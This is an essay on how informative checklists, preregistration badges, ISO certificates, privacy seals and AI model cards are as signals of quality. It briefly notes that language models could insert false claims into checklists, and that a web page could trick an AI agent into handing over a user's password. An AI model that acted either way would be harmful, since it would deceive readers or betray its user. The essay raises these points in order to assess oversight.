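Software could remove the cost that keeps journals from checking. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify which PRISMA items were reported in the text of systematic reviews, using human ratings as the answer key. The models were right 45% of the time without the checklist and about 79% of the time when given the checklist. The researchers then ran one model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 reviews. It recognized 95.1% of the reported items (its sensitivity) and caught 49.3% of the omissions (its specificity).

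The table compares it with GPT-5, which Kataoka and colleagues tested on ten reviews. The likelihood ratios are calculated from their figures. The ratio for a pass is the probability that a reported item passes divided by the probability that a missing item passes. The ratio for a flag is the probability that a missing item is flagged divided by the probability that a reported item is flagged.

| | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5 |
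|---|---|---|
| Recognizes a reported item | 95% | 77% |
| Catches an omission | 49% | 86% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 10 | 3.8 |
| Cost per review | $0.03 | $0.18 |

A pass from Qwen3-Max is weak evidence that a paper reports a checklist item. Authors had reported about 63% of the items in the 120 reviews, and a pass raises the chance that an item was reported only to 76%. A flag is much more informative, since about 85% of flagged items are missing. For 14 of the checklist items, however, the model missed every omission. An editor could sensibly use such a model to find problems for a person to confirm, but not to certify a paper as complete. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

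Authors can use the same software. A language model that can find an item in a manuscript can also fill in the checklist, which removes most of the effort that once separated careful authors from careless ones. A completed checklist would then be even weaker evidence that the work was done than it was at PLOS ONE. Authors can also run a checker before they submit and revise until every item passes. That helps readers if the authors add true details they had forgotten, such as the date of a search. But a model can just as easily add a false statement that two people screened the studies independently when only one did. A checker that reads only the paper can't catch this, however accurate it becomes. It would need outside evidence, such as the screening records or a plan the authors registered in advance.

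### How much of this is ritual?

Completing the checklist could fairly be called a ritual at PLOS ONE, where nine in ten authors in the checklist group filled in the form and the papers hardly changed. It was more than that at Nature's journals, where authors began to disclose weaknesses they used to leave out, and at BMJ Open, where authors supplied most of the missing information once someone told them what it was. The difference seems to depend largely on whether anyone compared the form with the paper, although only the BMJ Open trial tested this directly, with 24 manuscripts.

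The evidence for a decline over time is much weaker. A completed checklist that nobody checks is a poor signal, but it may have been one from the start. In Nature's journals, reporting appeared to keep improving after the checklist was introduced, and Page and Moher found higher adherence to nearly every PRISMA item in reviews from 2010 onward than in their whole sample. To show that checklists become less reliable as people get practice at completing them, researchers would have to compare completed checklists with the papers at the same journal several years apart, and none of these studies did that.

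## What happened when journals gave badges for preregistration?

Someone who reads only a finished paper can't tell whether its authors changed their methods after seeing the results. Preregistration lets readers check by comparing the paper with a dated plan that the authors posted in a public online archive beforehand. The law requires registration for many clinical trials, but psychologists could choose whether to preregister. In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began offering a badge to those who did.

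### Why researchers commit to a plan

Researchers decide when to stop recruiting participants, whom to leave out, whether to transform the data and which other factors to adjust for. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Klonsky (2024), in *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis*, imagines a dataset that allows eight reasonable ways of testing whether two variables are related. If the variables are unrelated, a single test at the usual threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. Tests on the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

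P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Researchers can do it without meaning to, because seeing the data affects which analysis seems sensible. P-hacking probably helps explain why so many findings in psychology fail to replicate. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) cites a large project that repeated 100 published studies, in which the number with significant results dropped from 97 to 36.

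A detailed plan leaves researchers fewer choices once they have seen the data. If they depart from it anyway, readers can find out.

### What it took to get a badge

Authors applied for the badge after the journal accepted their paper. They filled in a form declaring that a plan was permanently available in an open archive, and could use the same form to disclose any departures from the plan. Nobody reviewed the plan. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preregistration of Research Plans*, a paper that reported several studies qualified if its authors had preregistered just one.

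A vague plan takes less work than a detailed one and leaves the researcher freer, yet both earned the same badge. In Spence's terms, the badge did little to distinguish careful researchers from careless ones, because careless researchers could earn it with almost no effort. But the reward was also small. The badge came too late to help a paper get accepted, so researchers had less reason to game it than if publication had depended on it.

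### Comparing the plans with the papers

Claesen and colleagues examined all 23 articles that carried the badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 plans, but they had to exclude 11 before making any comparisons. For four of these, they couldn't tell which document was the final plan. The other seven lacked basic details, and six of those didn't describe the statistical analysis at all.

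That left 27 studies. Two followed their plans on all six points the researchers checked, and one departed from its plan but disclosed every change. The other 24 contained at least one change that the authors had not fully disclosed, and in nine of these the authors had fully disclosed none of the changes. The table shows the three points on which authors most often departed from their plans.

| 27 badged studies | No departure | All departures disclosed | Some or all undisclosed |
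|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding data | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Some of the changes were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake, and said so. Several authors had not mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses because they considered it routine, and others had changed their analysis because a reviewer suggested it. Claesen and colleagues counted all departures equally and did not assess whether any affected a result, so we can't tell from "24 of 27" how many of the findings are wrong.

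The auditors also scored vague plans leniently. If a plan listed some possible predictors and the paper reported a specific model that used them, they counted the study as following its plan. An author could therefore get a clean score by promising very little, so this kind of audit understates the problem for the vaguest plans.

Larger samples gave similar results. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies that had earned a badge or a prize for preregistration. The plans often lacked methodological detail, and researchers frequently departed from them without disclosing it. Researchers who used a more comprehensive template typically wrote plans that were easier for someone else to carry out.

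*Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that statistically combine the results of earlier studies. Of 1,403 such papers from 2021, 27% had a working preregistration. The researchers randomly picked 100 of these and compared each paper with its plan on 23 decisions taken from a version of PRISMA for study plans. The median plan covered 13 of these decisions. Only 37% of the plans explained how the researchers would check for publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to get published. All 100 papers departed from their plans, and the median paper did so nine times, with eight departures undisclosed.

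These numbers look worse than those for the first badged studies, but they aren't evidence of decline, because Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues checked many more decisions in a different kind of research, and most of their papers came from a registry for reviews rather than a badge program.

### Were the results of preregistered studies sounder?

Departures from a plan do the most harm when they let bias into the results. *Preregistration in practice* tested for such bias by comparing 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. If preregistration prevents p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer positive results and smaller effects. They had neither, and they didn't contain fewer statistical errors. But they more often included a power analysis, which estimates how many participants a study needs to detect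 an effect. They also typically had larger samples, with an average of 960 participants against 537, according to van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*.

The badge was therefore a useful sign of a larger study, but not of less p-hacking.

The larger samples also complicate the finding on positive results, because larger studies detect more of the real effects. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, and ordinary studies get positive results for 60% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones. Then 37.5% of all results are positive. If preregistered studies get positive results for 70% of the true hypotheses and only 5% of the false ones, the share is again 37.5%, but the proportion of positive results that are false drops from 20% to 7%. An equal share of positive results could therefore hide a real improvement. The finding on effect sizes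 is harder to explain away like this, since less p-hacking and larger samples should both have made the reported effects smaller.

These researchers chose to preregister. They may have been more careful to begin with, in which case they might have recruited larger samples even without preregistering. They may also have preferred to preregister hypotheses that their pilot studies already supported, which would raise the share of positive results without any dishonesty. Matching studies by topic doesn't rule out either possibility.

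Evidence from economics suggests that preregistration is a useful signal only when it comes with a complete analysis plan. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking tends to produce a surplus of results just past the threshold for significance, so they could estimate its extent from the distribution of these statistics. Preregistered studies as a group looked no better than the rest, but those with a complete pre-analysis plan, which sets out the tests in advance, showed significantly less p-hacking. Economists who write complete plans may be unusually scrupulous, so this comparison doesn't prove that the plans restrained them. Readers could still use a complete plan to help decide which results to trust.

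### The open-data badge

*Psychological Science* introduced a badge for sharing data at the same time. According to *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, less than 3% of the journal's articles reported open data before the badges, compared with 39% in the first half of 2015. The rate stayed low at comparison journals. Data with a badge were also more likely to be available, correct, usable and complete than data that authors said they had shared without a badge. The badge may not have caused all of the increase, since the journal changed other policies around the same time. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes a randomized trial at *BMJ Open* in which offering a badge did not persuade researchers to share their data.

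Authors who applied for the open data badge certified that an independent researcher could reproduce their results from what they had shared. In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) tested this by repeating the calculations behind a few paragraphs of fairly simple results from each of 25 articles from 2014 and 2015. They could reproduce all the chosen numbers in nine articles (36%), and in another six with the original authors' help. Of the 789 numbers checked, 37 were still off by more than 10%, but none of the errors seemed to undermine an article's conclusions. The most common cause was an unclear description of the analysis.

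In April 2019 the journal published its first issue in which every research article had the badge. *What's in a badge?* (Crüwell, Apthorp and Baker, 2023) reports that at least three researchers tried to reproduce each of the 14 articles without help from the authors. They rated one exactly reproducible and three more essentially so. Eight did not provide enough information to be reproduced even in principle, mostly because the authors had not shared their analysis code. The journal asked for code in its guidelines but did not mention it on the form that authors filled in. Patricia Bauer, the editor at the time, pointed this out in the authors' defense and apologized for the discrepancy. Authors did have to confirm on the form that they had shared enough to reproduce every result, which was not true for these eight articles. But because the form did not mention code, they may have misjudged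 how much was enough, so the missing code is weak evidence of gaming.

Crüwell and colleagues call their result a slight improvement on 2014–15, although 4 of 14 is 29% and the earlier figure was 36%. This may be because Hardwicke and colleagues drew only on the 35 out of 47 badged articles that an earlier study had found to have usable data. If the other 12 count as failures, the earlier figure falls to about 27%. The two checks differed in other ways and 14 articles is a small sample, so the safest reading is that badged data were about as reproducible in 2019 as at the start, though more authors held the badge. Within the April 2019 issue, the badge didn't distinguish articles that were exactly reproducible from those that weren't reproducible at all.

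### Why the journal withdrew its badges

*Psychological Science* dropped all three of its original badges in 2024 (the third was for sharing research materials). It had awarded 844 of them by the end of 2022, including 296 for preregistration. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* gives the editors' reasons. Evidence had accumulated that authors departed from their plans and often didn't report it, and a paper could earn the badge no matter how little detail its plan contained. Eric Eich, the editor who introduced the badges, had also intended them as an interim incentive. *Fixing science means an end to gaming the system* (2024) is harsher. It says authors gamed the system when they earned a badge for a whole paper with a minimal plan, or with a plan for only one of its studies. The journal bears some of the blame, though, because its rules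 allowed both.

Authors must now state which parts of each study they preregistered and whether they departed from the plan. The journal encourages them to list the departures in a table. Reviewers and editors then judge how much each departure, and each decision missing from the plan, adds to the risk of bias. Simine Vazire, the editor-in-chief, insists that they examine studies that weren't preregistered just as closely. Otherwise preregistering would only give reviewers more to criticize, and researchers would be safer not doing it.

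The journal also created a new badge, for computational reproducibility. Authors earn it only if a team of specialist editors can reproduce their results within a reasonable time. Reproducing results takes far more work than collecting a form. Hardwicke and colleagues spent a median of seven hours per article, and they checked only part of each one.

The new rules allow departures from a preregistered plan because following a bad plan can be worse than changing it. Klonsky recalls that early in his career, an analysis he had planned for months found a publishable relationship between a bodily measure and a diagnostic questionnaire. He then noticed an outlier, and when he removed it, the relationship disappeared. If he had preregistered the analysis and followed it exactly, he could have published a false finding with a badge. A supporter of preregistration would reply that he could have reported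 both analyses, as some badged papers did. One team disclosed that it had excluded four participants whom its plan would have kept, and reported that including them made no difference.

That defense works only for changes that authors disclose, and in the audits they had not disclosed most of their changes. Editors did not reliably catch the undisclosed ones. Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton, who designed the table of departures, surveyed 34 psychology journal editors. The editors said they personally checked papers against their plans about 65% of the time. They also said a reported departure would not much change their view of a manuscript, but they would react badly to finding an unreported one. Authors who believed this would have good reason to disclose their changes.

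### Accepting the paper before the results exist

A Registered Report requires more than archiving a plan. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, authors submit their introduction, methods and planned analyses before they do the research, so reviewers can criticize the plan while there is still time to improve it. If the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle, whatever the results. Authors may still explore their data, as long as they label those analyses as exploratory.

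Registered Reports remove much of the motive for p-hacking, because a significant result no longer helps the authors get published. Badges left that motive in place. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that Registered Reports in psychology supported their hypotheses far less often than ordinary articles did. Part of that gap may exist because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. In the 193 matched pairs, by contrast, preregistration made no visible difference to the share of positive results.

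Registered Reports don't fix everything. Claesen and colleagues note that some journals did not give readers access to the plans they had accepted. Crüwell and colleagues cite a check of 62 Registered Reports in which 36 provided both data and code, and only 21 of those (34% of the total) were reproducible. That rate is not much better than for articles with open-data badges.

### Did the badge decline, or was it weak from the start?

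Klonsky sees the badge as a case of Campbell's law. He argues that hypotheses, significance tests and multi-study papers were useful tools until psychologists began treating them as marks of good science, and that each was corrupted as researchers pursued it as a mark. He expects the same to happen to preregistration, and cites the undisclosed changes that Claesen and colleagues found as early evidence.

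The timing doesn't fit this account well. Those changes come from the first articles to carry the badge, whose authors had volunteered and had had little chance to learn how to exploit it. Among 300 studies that journals published between 2017 and 2020, van den Akker and colleagues found no change over time in how specific the plans were or how well the papers matched them. If practice had made things worse, at least one of these should have declined. A small review of gambling research, which Claesen and colleagues cite, found that plans became more specific over the same years and that researchers followed them more closely. The preregistration badge seems to have been a weak signal from the beginning, mainly because nobody checked what it certified.

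A decline is still possible, because these audits measured only how well plans matched papers. Tracking the likelihood ratio would require comparing p-hacking in badged and unbadged studies year by year, and none of the audits did that. They would also miss the abuse that worries Klonsky most, writing the plan after seeing the results. An archive records when a plan arrived but not when the researchers first looked at their data. A plan written afterward could therefore match the paper perfectly, and an auditor would count the study among the few with no departures.

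## What do ISO certificates and purchased audits reveal about the firms that hold them?

Preregistration badges were weak signals mainly because nobody checked what they certified. An ISO certificate requires an audit, so it should be more informative, but the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, who mostly examines procedures rather than results.

### How a firm gets certified

ISO publishes management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment, but doesn't certify anyone. A firm that wants a certificate writes down its policies, objectives, responsibilities and procedures, often with a consultant's help. It then hires a certification body, whose auditors compare the documents with the standard and are supposed to confirm that staff follow them. The auditors normally return every year for a shorter visit and every three years for a full renewal.

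*Faking ISO 9001 in China* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2019) describes a chain of oversight in which the International Accreditation Forum assesses national accreditation bodies, which approve the certification bodies that audit firms. But ISO doesn't require certification bodies to be accredited, so anyone can issue certificates.

An auditor who fails too many firms may lose them to a more lenient competitor. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors reported pollution more truthfully when factories no longer chose and paid them.

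ISO 14001 puts no limit on emissions, so even a strict auditor would not be certifying that a firm pollutes little. The environmental manager of a certified magnesium plant said, "Your factory can be a big polluter and still be certified."

### What nine factories did with ISO 14001

That manager was one of 82 people Boiral (2007) interviewed at nine Canadian factories for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*. All nine factories had held the certificate for at least two years. The interviewees included environmental specialists, managers and production workers, about a third of whom had no part in running the ISO system.

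Nearly 60% of them thought certification had improved the factory's environmental performance, but few could give a convincing example. Boiral therefore collected each site's figures on its main environmental problems and found no conclusive improvement that certification could explain. The table gives four of the cases.

| Factory | Reported improvement | Boiral's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Bus maker | Fewer spills, less energy use and less of some kinds of waste | The factory had cut production in an economic downturn |
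| Aluminum smelter | Lower environmental impact | Main pollutants per ton of aluminum had risen since certification, after years of decline |
| Magnesium plant | Lower emissions of greenhouse gases and acid | Emissions had been falling at a fairly steady rate for five years |
| Lumber mill | 73% less use of chemicals | The cut came from programs introduced with ISO 14001, but spills and wood waste showed no clear improvement |

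At most of the factories, daily work had little to do with the certified system. About half of the production workers admitted that people rarely consulted the documents. One asked whether ISO 14001 was about the environment or quality, and another recalled being trained two or three days before the auditors came. Boiral compares the preparations to students reviewing their notes before a final exam. When a factory knows the audit date, the audit can easily measure how well it prepared rather than how it normally works.

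The certificate still brought some practical benefits. Some factories improved their emergency plans, and two answered complaints from the public faster. About 60% of the environmental specialists said the standard gave their work more legitimacy, which helped them get attention and resources. A manager at one paper mill recalled that the executive committee had rarely discussed environmental issues before but now looked into problems. Power allowed for this kind of benefit.

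Seven of the nine factories already met most of the requirements before they sought the certificate. For them, as one manager said, the task was mainly to write down what they were already doing. Accurately describing a good system isn't gaming, and a certificate that mostly goes to factories with good systems could be a useful signal even if it doesn't change how they operate. If writing documents teaches better practice, the gains should have been largest at the other two factories, which had further to go. One of these, the lumber mill, made the large cut in chemicals, but the other, a car-parts maker, showed no significant improvement on its main indicators.

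We can't tell from the nine factories what would have happened without certification; the magnesium plant's emissions might have stopped falling. Boiral cites a 2005 study by Philippe Barla that had a comparison group. It found no significant environmental improvement from certification at Quebec paper mills, and uncertified mills did better on two major measures of water pollution.

### How many certificates are for show?

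Larger samples suggest that certified sites differ greatly from one another. Yin and Schmeidler (2009), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, surveyed American certificate holders and found that they had implemented the standard very differently. Other researchers graded how well facilities implemented the standard and found that thorough implementers performed better environmentally than uncertified facilities. Poor implementers did not, and neither did certified facilities as a group. The certificate could therefore be a good signal if buyers could tell thorough implementers from poor ones, but both have the same certificate.

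We can roughly estimate the likelihood ratio from an OECD survey. Managers at 4,186 manufacturing sites in seven countries answered it, and a later analysis used 1,961 of those sites. We can count a site as "symbolic" if its manager said corporate image was a very important reason for its environmental practices but reported reductions in no more than two of five kinds of environmental impact.

| | Symbolic sites | Other sites |
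|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 535 | 1,426 |
| Held ISO 14001 | 154 (29%) | 491 (34%) |

The certificate provides very little evidence about whether a site is symbolic, because other sites were about 1.2 times as likely as symbolic ones to hold it. A buyer who picked a certified site at random would get a symbolic one 24% of the time, compared with 29% if they picked an uncertified site.

Concern for image seems to have led some weaker performers to get certified. Among sites of the same size in the same country that had made the same small number of improvements, the odds of holding the certificate were about 1.9 times as high if the manager considered image very important. Among sites that had improved more, image made hardly any difference. These are managers' own answers, and a site that had cut its pollution before the survey's three-year window could wrongly count as symbolic, so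 the true ratio could be higher than 1.2.

### Better firms, or firms made better?

The best evidence in favor of certificates concerns workplace injuries under OHSAS 18001, a safety standard of the same type as ISO 14001 that later became the basis for ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined OHSAS 18001 certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and found that certified workplaces were safer.

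Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces, and certification appears to have reduced them further. To estimate the effect of certification, the study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Comparing changes keeps a workplace's earlier safety record from being counted as an effect of certification. By this estimate, certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and it led to 24% fewer cases serious enough to restrict a worker's duties or move them to other work.

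Suppose that ordinary workplaces have 100 injuries a year and that those about to seek a certificate have 90 (an invented figure). If certification reduces injuries by 20%, certified workplaces will have 72. A buyer choosing between suppliers can expect 28% fewer injuries at a certified one, whatever the cause. A regulator who required every workplace to get certified could expect injuries at the ordinary ones to fall by 20% at most, from 100 to 80. They might fall by less, because reluctant firms may put less effort into the system than volunteers did.

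One reason for caution is that the certifiers themselves supplied the certification records, through an industry association, according to *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, by the certification company Bureau Veritas. The injury figures are more independent, but employers report them, and a firm that wants to keep its certificate might report fewer of its minor injuries. Matching also can't rule out that some firms hired a better safety manager who both reduced injuries and suggested certification.

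Still, this is much stronger evidence than interviews at nine factories, and it shows that outsiders can learn something about a firm's results from a certificate for its procedures. One possible reason safety certificates work better than environmental ones is that injuries depend heavily on what workers do every day, which procedures can change, whereas a smelter's emissions depend more on its equipment.

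Some evidence also favors ISO 9001. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted the standard with a matched group that did not, nearly 1,000 companies in all. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and payrolls grew faster.

Growth matters to a buyer who wants a supplier that will still exist in five years, but it is poor evidence of better products, because the certificate may attract customers by itself. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King found signs of this in 2006, using 11 years of data on American manufacturers. Certified facilities grew faster after certification, and improvements in their operations did not account for the growth. The gain was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers, as signaling theory predicts. This shows that buyers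 believed the certificate was informative. The injury data are a more direct test than sales of whether they were right.

The broader research on certification is mostly favorable but can't establish what certification causes. A World Bank review, *The effects of adopting internationals standards*, covers 11 studies from high-income countries and 17 from poorer ones. Most link standards to higher sales, productivity and wages. None was a randomized trial, and according to the review, studies with favorable results may have been more likely to get published.

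### Buying a certificate in China

Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral liken an ISO certificate to a university degree, which some people buy without studying. They identified four kinds of fake from interviews between 2014 and 2016 with 40 quality managers, consultants and auditors with experience in China. The country had close to 300,000 ISO 9001 certificates, more than any other.

| Kind of fake | What the firm has | Would a buyer who checks with the issuer and its accreditor notice? |
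|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | A doctored copy of a real certificate | Yes, if the issuer replies |
| Unaccredited | A certificate from a body with no recognized accreditation | Yes |
| Paperwork only | An accredited certificate for a generic manual | No |
| Implemented but not in use | An accredited certificate, a fuller system written by consultants, and false records for the auditors | No |

About 70% of the interviewees thought outright counterfeits were in the minority, because a firm could easily pay a little more for a real but undeserved certificate. One said he had been offered a certificate for about 6,000 euros. Sometimes the same company set up a firm's system and then audited it. About 70% said auditors might renew a certificate without visiting the firm.

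A certificate that any firm can buy for 6,000 euros costs careful and careless firms the same, so by Spence's reasoning it can't show which firms are careful. Several buyers had reached this conclusion and audited certified suppliers as thoroughly as uncertified ones.

It is hard to say how common the fakes are. One auditor put them at 50% of certificates, and a consultant said 75% broke the accreditation rules, but these are personal impressions. The researchers found interviewees partly through referrals, so the interviewees may have shared the same complaints, and consultants and auditors have reason to criticize cheaper competitors. In a United Nations survey of nearly 7,000 company representatives, 75% rated the credibility of certification bodies in China as good or very good. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral discount this because China's accreditation body promoted the survey, and respondents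 may have given the answers they thought were expected. Both sources are clearly slanted, and neither checked a random sample of certificates against the firms that held them.

Interviewees had more faith in the leading certification bodies, which suggests that buyers should look at who issued a certificate. Viswanathan and colleagues drew their records from some of the world's largest certifiers, so their results may not apply to certificates from obscure ones. Both studies' results could be correct for the certificates they covered.

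### Does the certificate mean less as more firms hold it?

Several findings fit the idea that certificates signal less as firms get more practice at obtaining them. Most of the interviewees in China agreed that getting an undeserved certificate had become faster and easier. The United Nations survey also found signs of faster certification. Overall, 7% of firms said they had gone from starting work to holding the certificate in less than three months, but the share was close to 12% among firms certified in the previous three years. The usual time is 12 to 18 months. Consultants with good templates could legitimately speed up the work, so the faster times don't prove that audits became laxer, but three months leaves little time for a firm to change how it works.

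Among small and medium-sized firms in Greece with ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001, later adopters were more likely to be responding to pressure or copying others, and less likely to carry out the requirements fully. If the same holds elsewhere, the average certificate holder becomes less diligent as adoption spreads, even if no individual firm becomes less diligent or learns to game the document.

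*Quality Management Standards, Institutionalization and Organizational Implications* follows manufacturers over time. As ISO 9000 (the family of standards that includes ISO 9001) became more established, certified firms' sales rose steadily and their chief executives' pay also rose. But their operational efficiency fell significantly, as did their Tobin's q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets.

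In Spence's loop, buyers reward a signal less once they find that it means less, so the rising sales are puzzling. Buyers may not have noticed the decline, or they may have kept requiring suppliers to have the certificate long after they stopped believing in it. If a supplier fails, a purchasing manager can more easily defend having chosen it if it was certified.

Jia and Chen, in *OHSAS 18001 and Economic Sustainability*, found that early adopters of the safety standard gained financially from the second to the fourth year after adoption, while late adopters gained only in the year of preparation. The certificate may have become less credible, but we would expect the same pattern even if every certificate were accurate, because a safe supplier loses its advantage as its competitors become safe too.

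None of these results measures signal directly, because none compares the quality of certified and uncertified firms year by year. Injury and certification records like those Viswanathan and colleagues used cover two decades, so researchers could calculate the safety gap between certified and uncertified workplaces for each year and see whether it shrank. If it did, they would also have to check whether certified workplaces got worse or uncertified ones got better.

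### The privacy seal that attracted worse websites

A certificate can also be a sign that its holder is less trustworthy. In the 2000s, websites paid TRUSTe for a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

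Sites that people have reason to distrust will buy a privacy seal if the requirements are easy to meet, which economists call adverse selection. These sites gain much more from the seal than a famous retailer, which gains little because its customers already trust it.

Suppose there are 10,000 websites, of which 250 are untrustworthy. If 10% of the untrustworthy sites and 4% of the trustworthy ones buy the seal, it appears on 25 untrustworthy sites and 390 trustworthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so seeing the seal should lower a visitor's trust. Yet 94% of the sites with the seal are trustworthy, so a visitor would probably never notice the problem without comparing them with the sites that have no seal.

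In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review of certified sites in more than 1,000 cases. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

Spence's reasoning suggests why safety certificates attracted safer workplaces while privacy seals attracted worse websites. A workplace that already trains its staff and records its accidents has less to do than a dangerous workplace to prepare for a serious audit. An untrustworthy website could get a privacy seal about as easily as an honest one, and had more to gain from it.

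### Security audits and the Delve allegations

Business customers often ask software suppliers for an independent auditor's report on their security. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for such audits. In 2026, critics citing leaked files alleged that Delve's customers had received near-identical audit reports. Delve denied the allegations.

Similar wording would not prove that the audits were fake, because auditors who test many small software companies against one standard have good reason to reuse a template even if they do every test. A report that describes a test nobody ran would be stronger evidence, as would a conclusion the auditor wrote before the company had supplied any evidence.

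Customers would struggle to notice either problem. Suppliers usually share security reports in confidence, so a customer sees only its own supplier's report. That report can look careful, but the customer can't check whether fifty others contain the same sentences. Publishing the reports, or letting a regulator collect them, would make copying much easier to find.

### ISO 42001, the certificate for managing AI

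ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. To conform, an organization that develops or uses AI must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, and correct problems. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate for several of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Each certificate covers only the products and activities within its defined scope.

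An AI developer that holds the certificate has persuaded an auditor that it has a process for managing AI risks. This is useful to know about a small, little-known company, but less useful for the largest developers, which already publish much more about their safety work.

The standard doesn't set a limit on dangerous capabilities or require a model to pass any specific test. The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and shows that it manages risk to that level. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one would refuse to release a model that gives useful help with biological weapons and the other would release it with a warning.

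The record of older certificates doesn't settle how informative the one for AI developers will be. The record of OHSAS 18001 suggests that certified developers could be safer on average, while that of ISO 14001 suggests that many might change little beyond their paperwork. Researchers could measure the effect of OHSAS 18001 because employers had to report injuries whether or not they were certified. AI developers have no comparable record of incidents, so it would be hard to tell whether a certificate made them safer.

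## How informative are AI model cards and system cards now?

AI developers write and publish their own model cards and system cards, whereas a company needs an auditor's approval to get an accredited ISO certificate. People who praise or criticize these cards often treat three questions as one: whether a card exists when the model comes out, how much it covers, and whether anything in it would change a reader's mind.

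### From two pages to 319

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of one or two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The document accompanied the release on June 9, 2026 of two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is for a small number of trusted partners. The document covers biological weapons, hacking, child safety, deception, the model's apparent welfare and dozens of performance tests.

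The reviewer, who writes up each major card, admits skipping parts of this one. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next version's card of over 200 pages, mainly covers what had changed. If dedicated readers skip parts, most customers surely do too, and almost nobody may read a damaging admission deep in the document.

Cards for models that anyone can download often lack specific safety information. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in January 2026. All but two models had a card, and about 75% had one with safety-specific fields. But developers often filled these fields with general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe any tests or failures.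 How much a card covered safety was almost unrelated to the model's popularity and depended more on its developer. Meta and Google used many more safety terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

Readers therefore learn almost nothing from the existence of a card on Hugging Face. Suppose that half of the 500 models come from careful developers and that both models without a card come from careless ones. All the careful developers' models have a card, and so do 99.2% of the careless developers' models, so the likelihood ratio is 1.01.

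### Late and missing cards

The largest developers still differ in whether they publish model cards on time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers took up the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. xAI and Midjourney shared no information about the risks of their main models, Grok 3 and Midjourney V7, or about any efforts to reduce those risks.

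Google and xAI both published more for later models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found detailed sections on safety tests in Google's documentation for Gemini 3. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 covered refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses at length. We can't tell whether criticism caused the improvement. But a late card is one of the few failings that outsiders can detect without the developer's help, by comparing the release dates of the model and its card.

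Developers of AI agents, which use a model to take actions such as browsing the web or buying tickets, sometimes publish a card for the model but not for the agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Leon Staufer, who led the work, says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by documenting the underlying language model. This leaves out risks that come from the agent's tools, memory and permissions. For example, a web page may trick an agent into handing over a user's password even if the model refuses requests to help with theft.

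### What the Transparency Index measures

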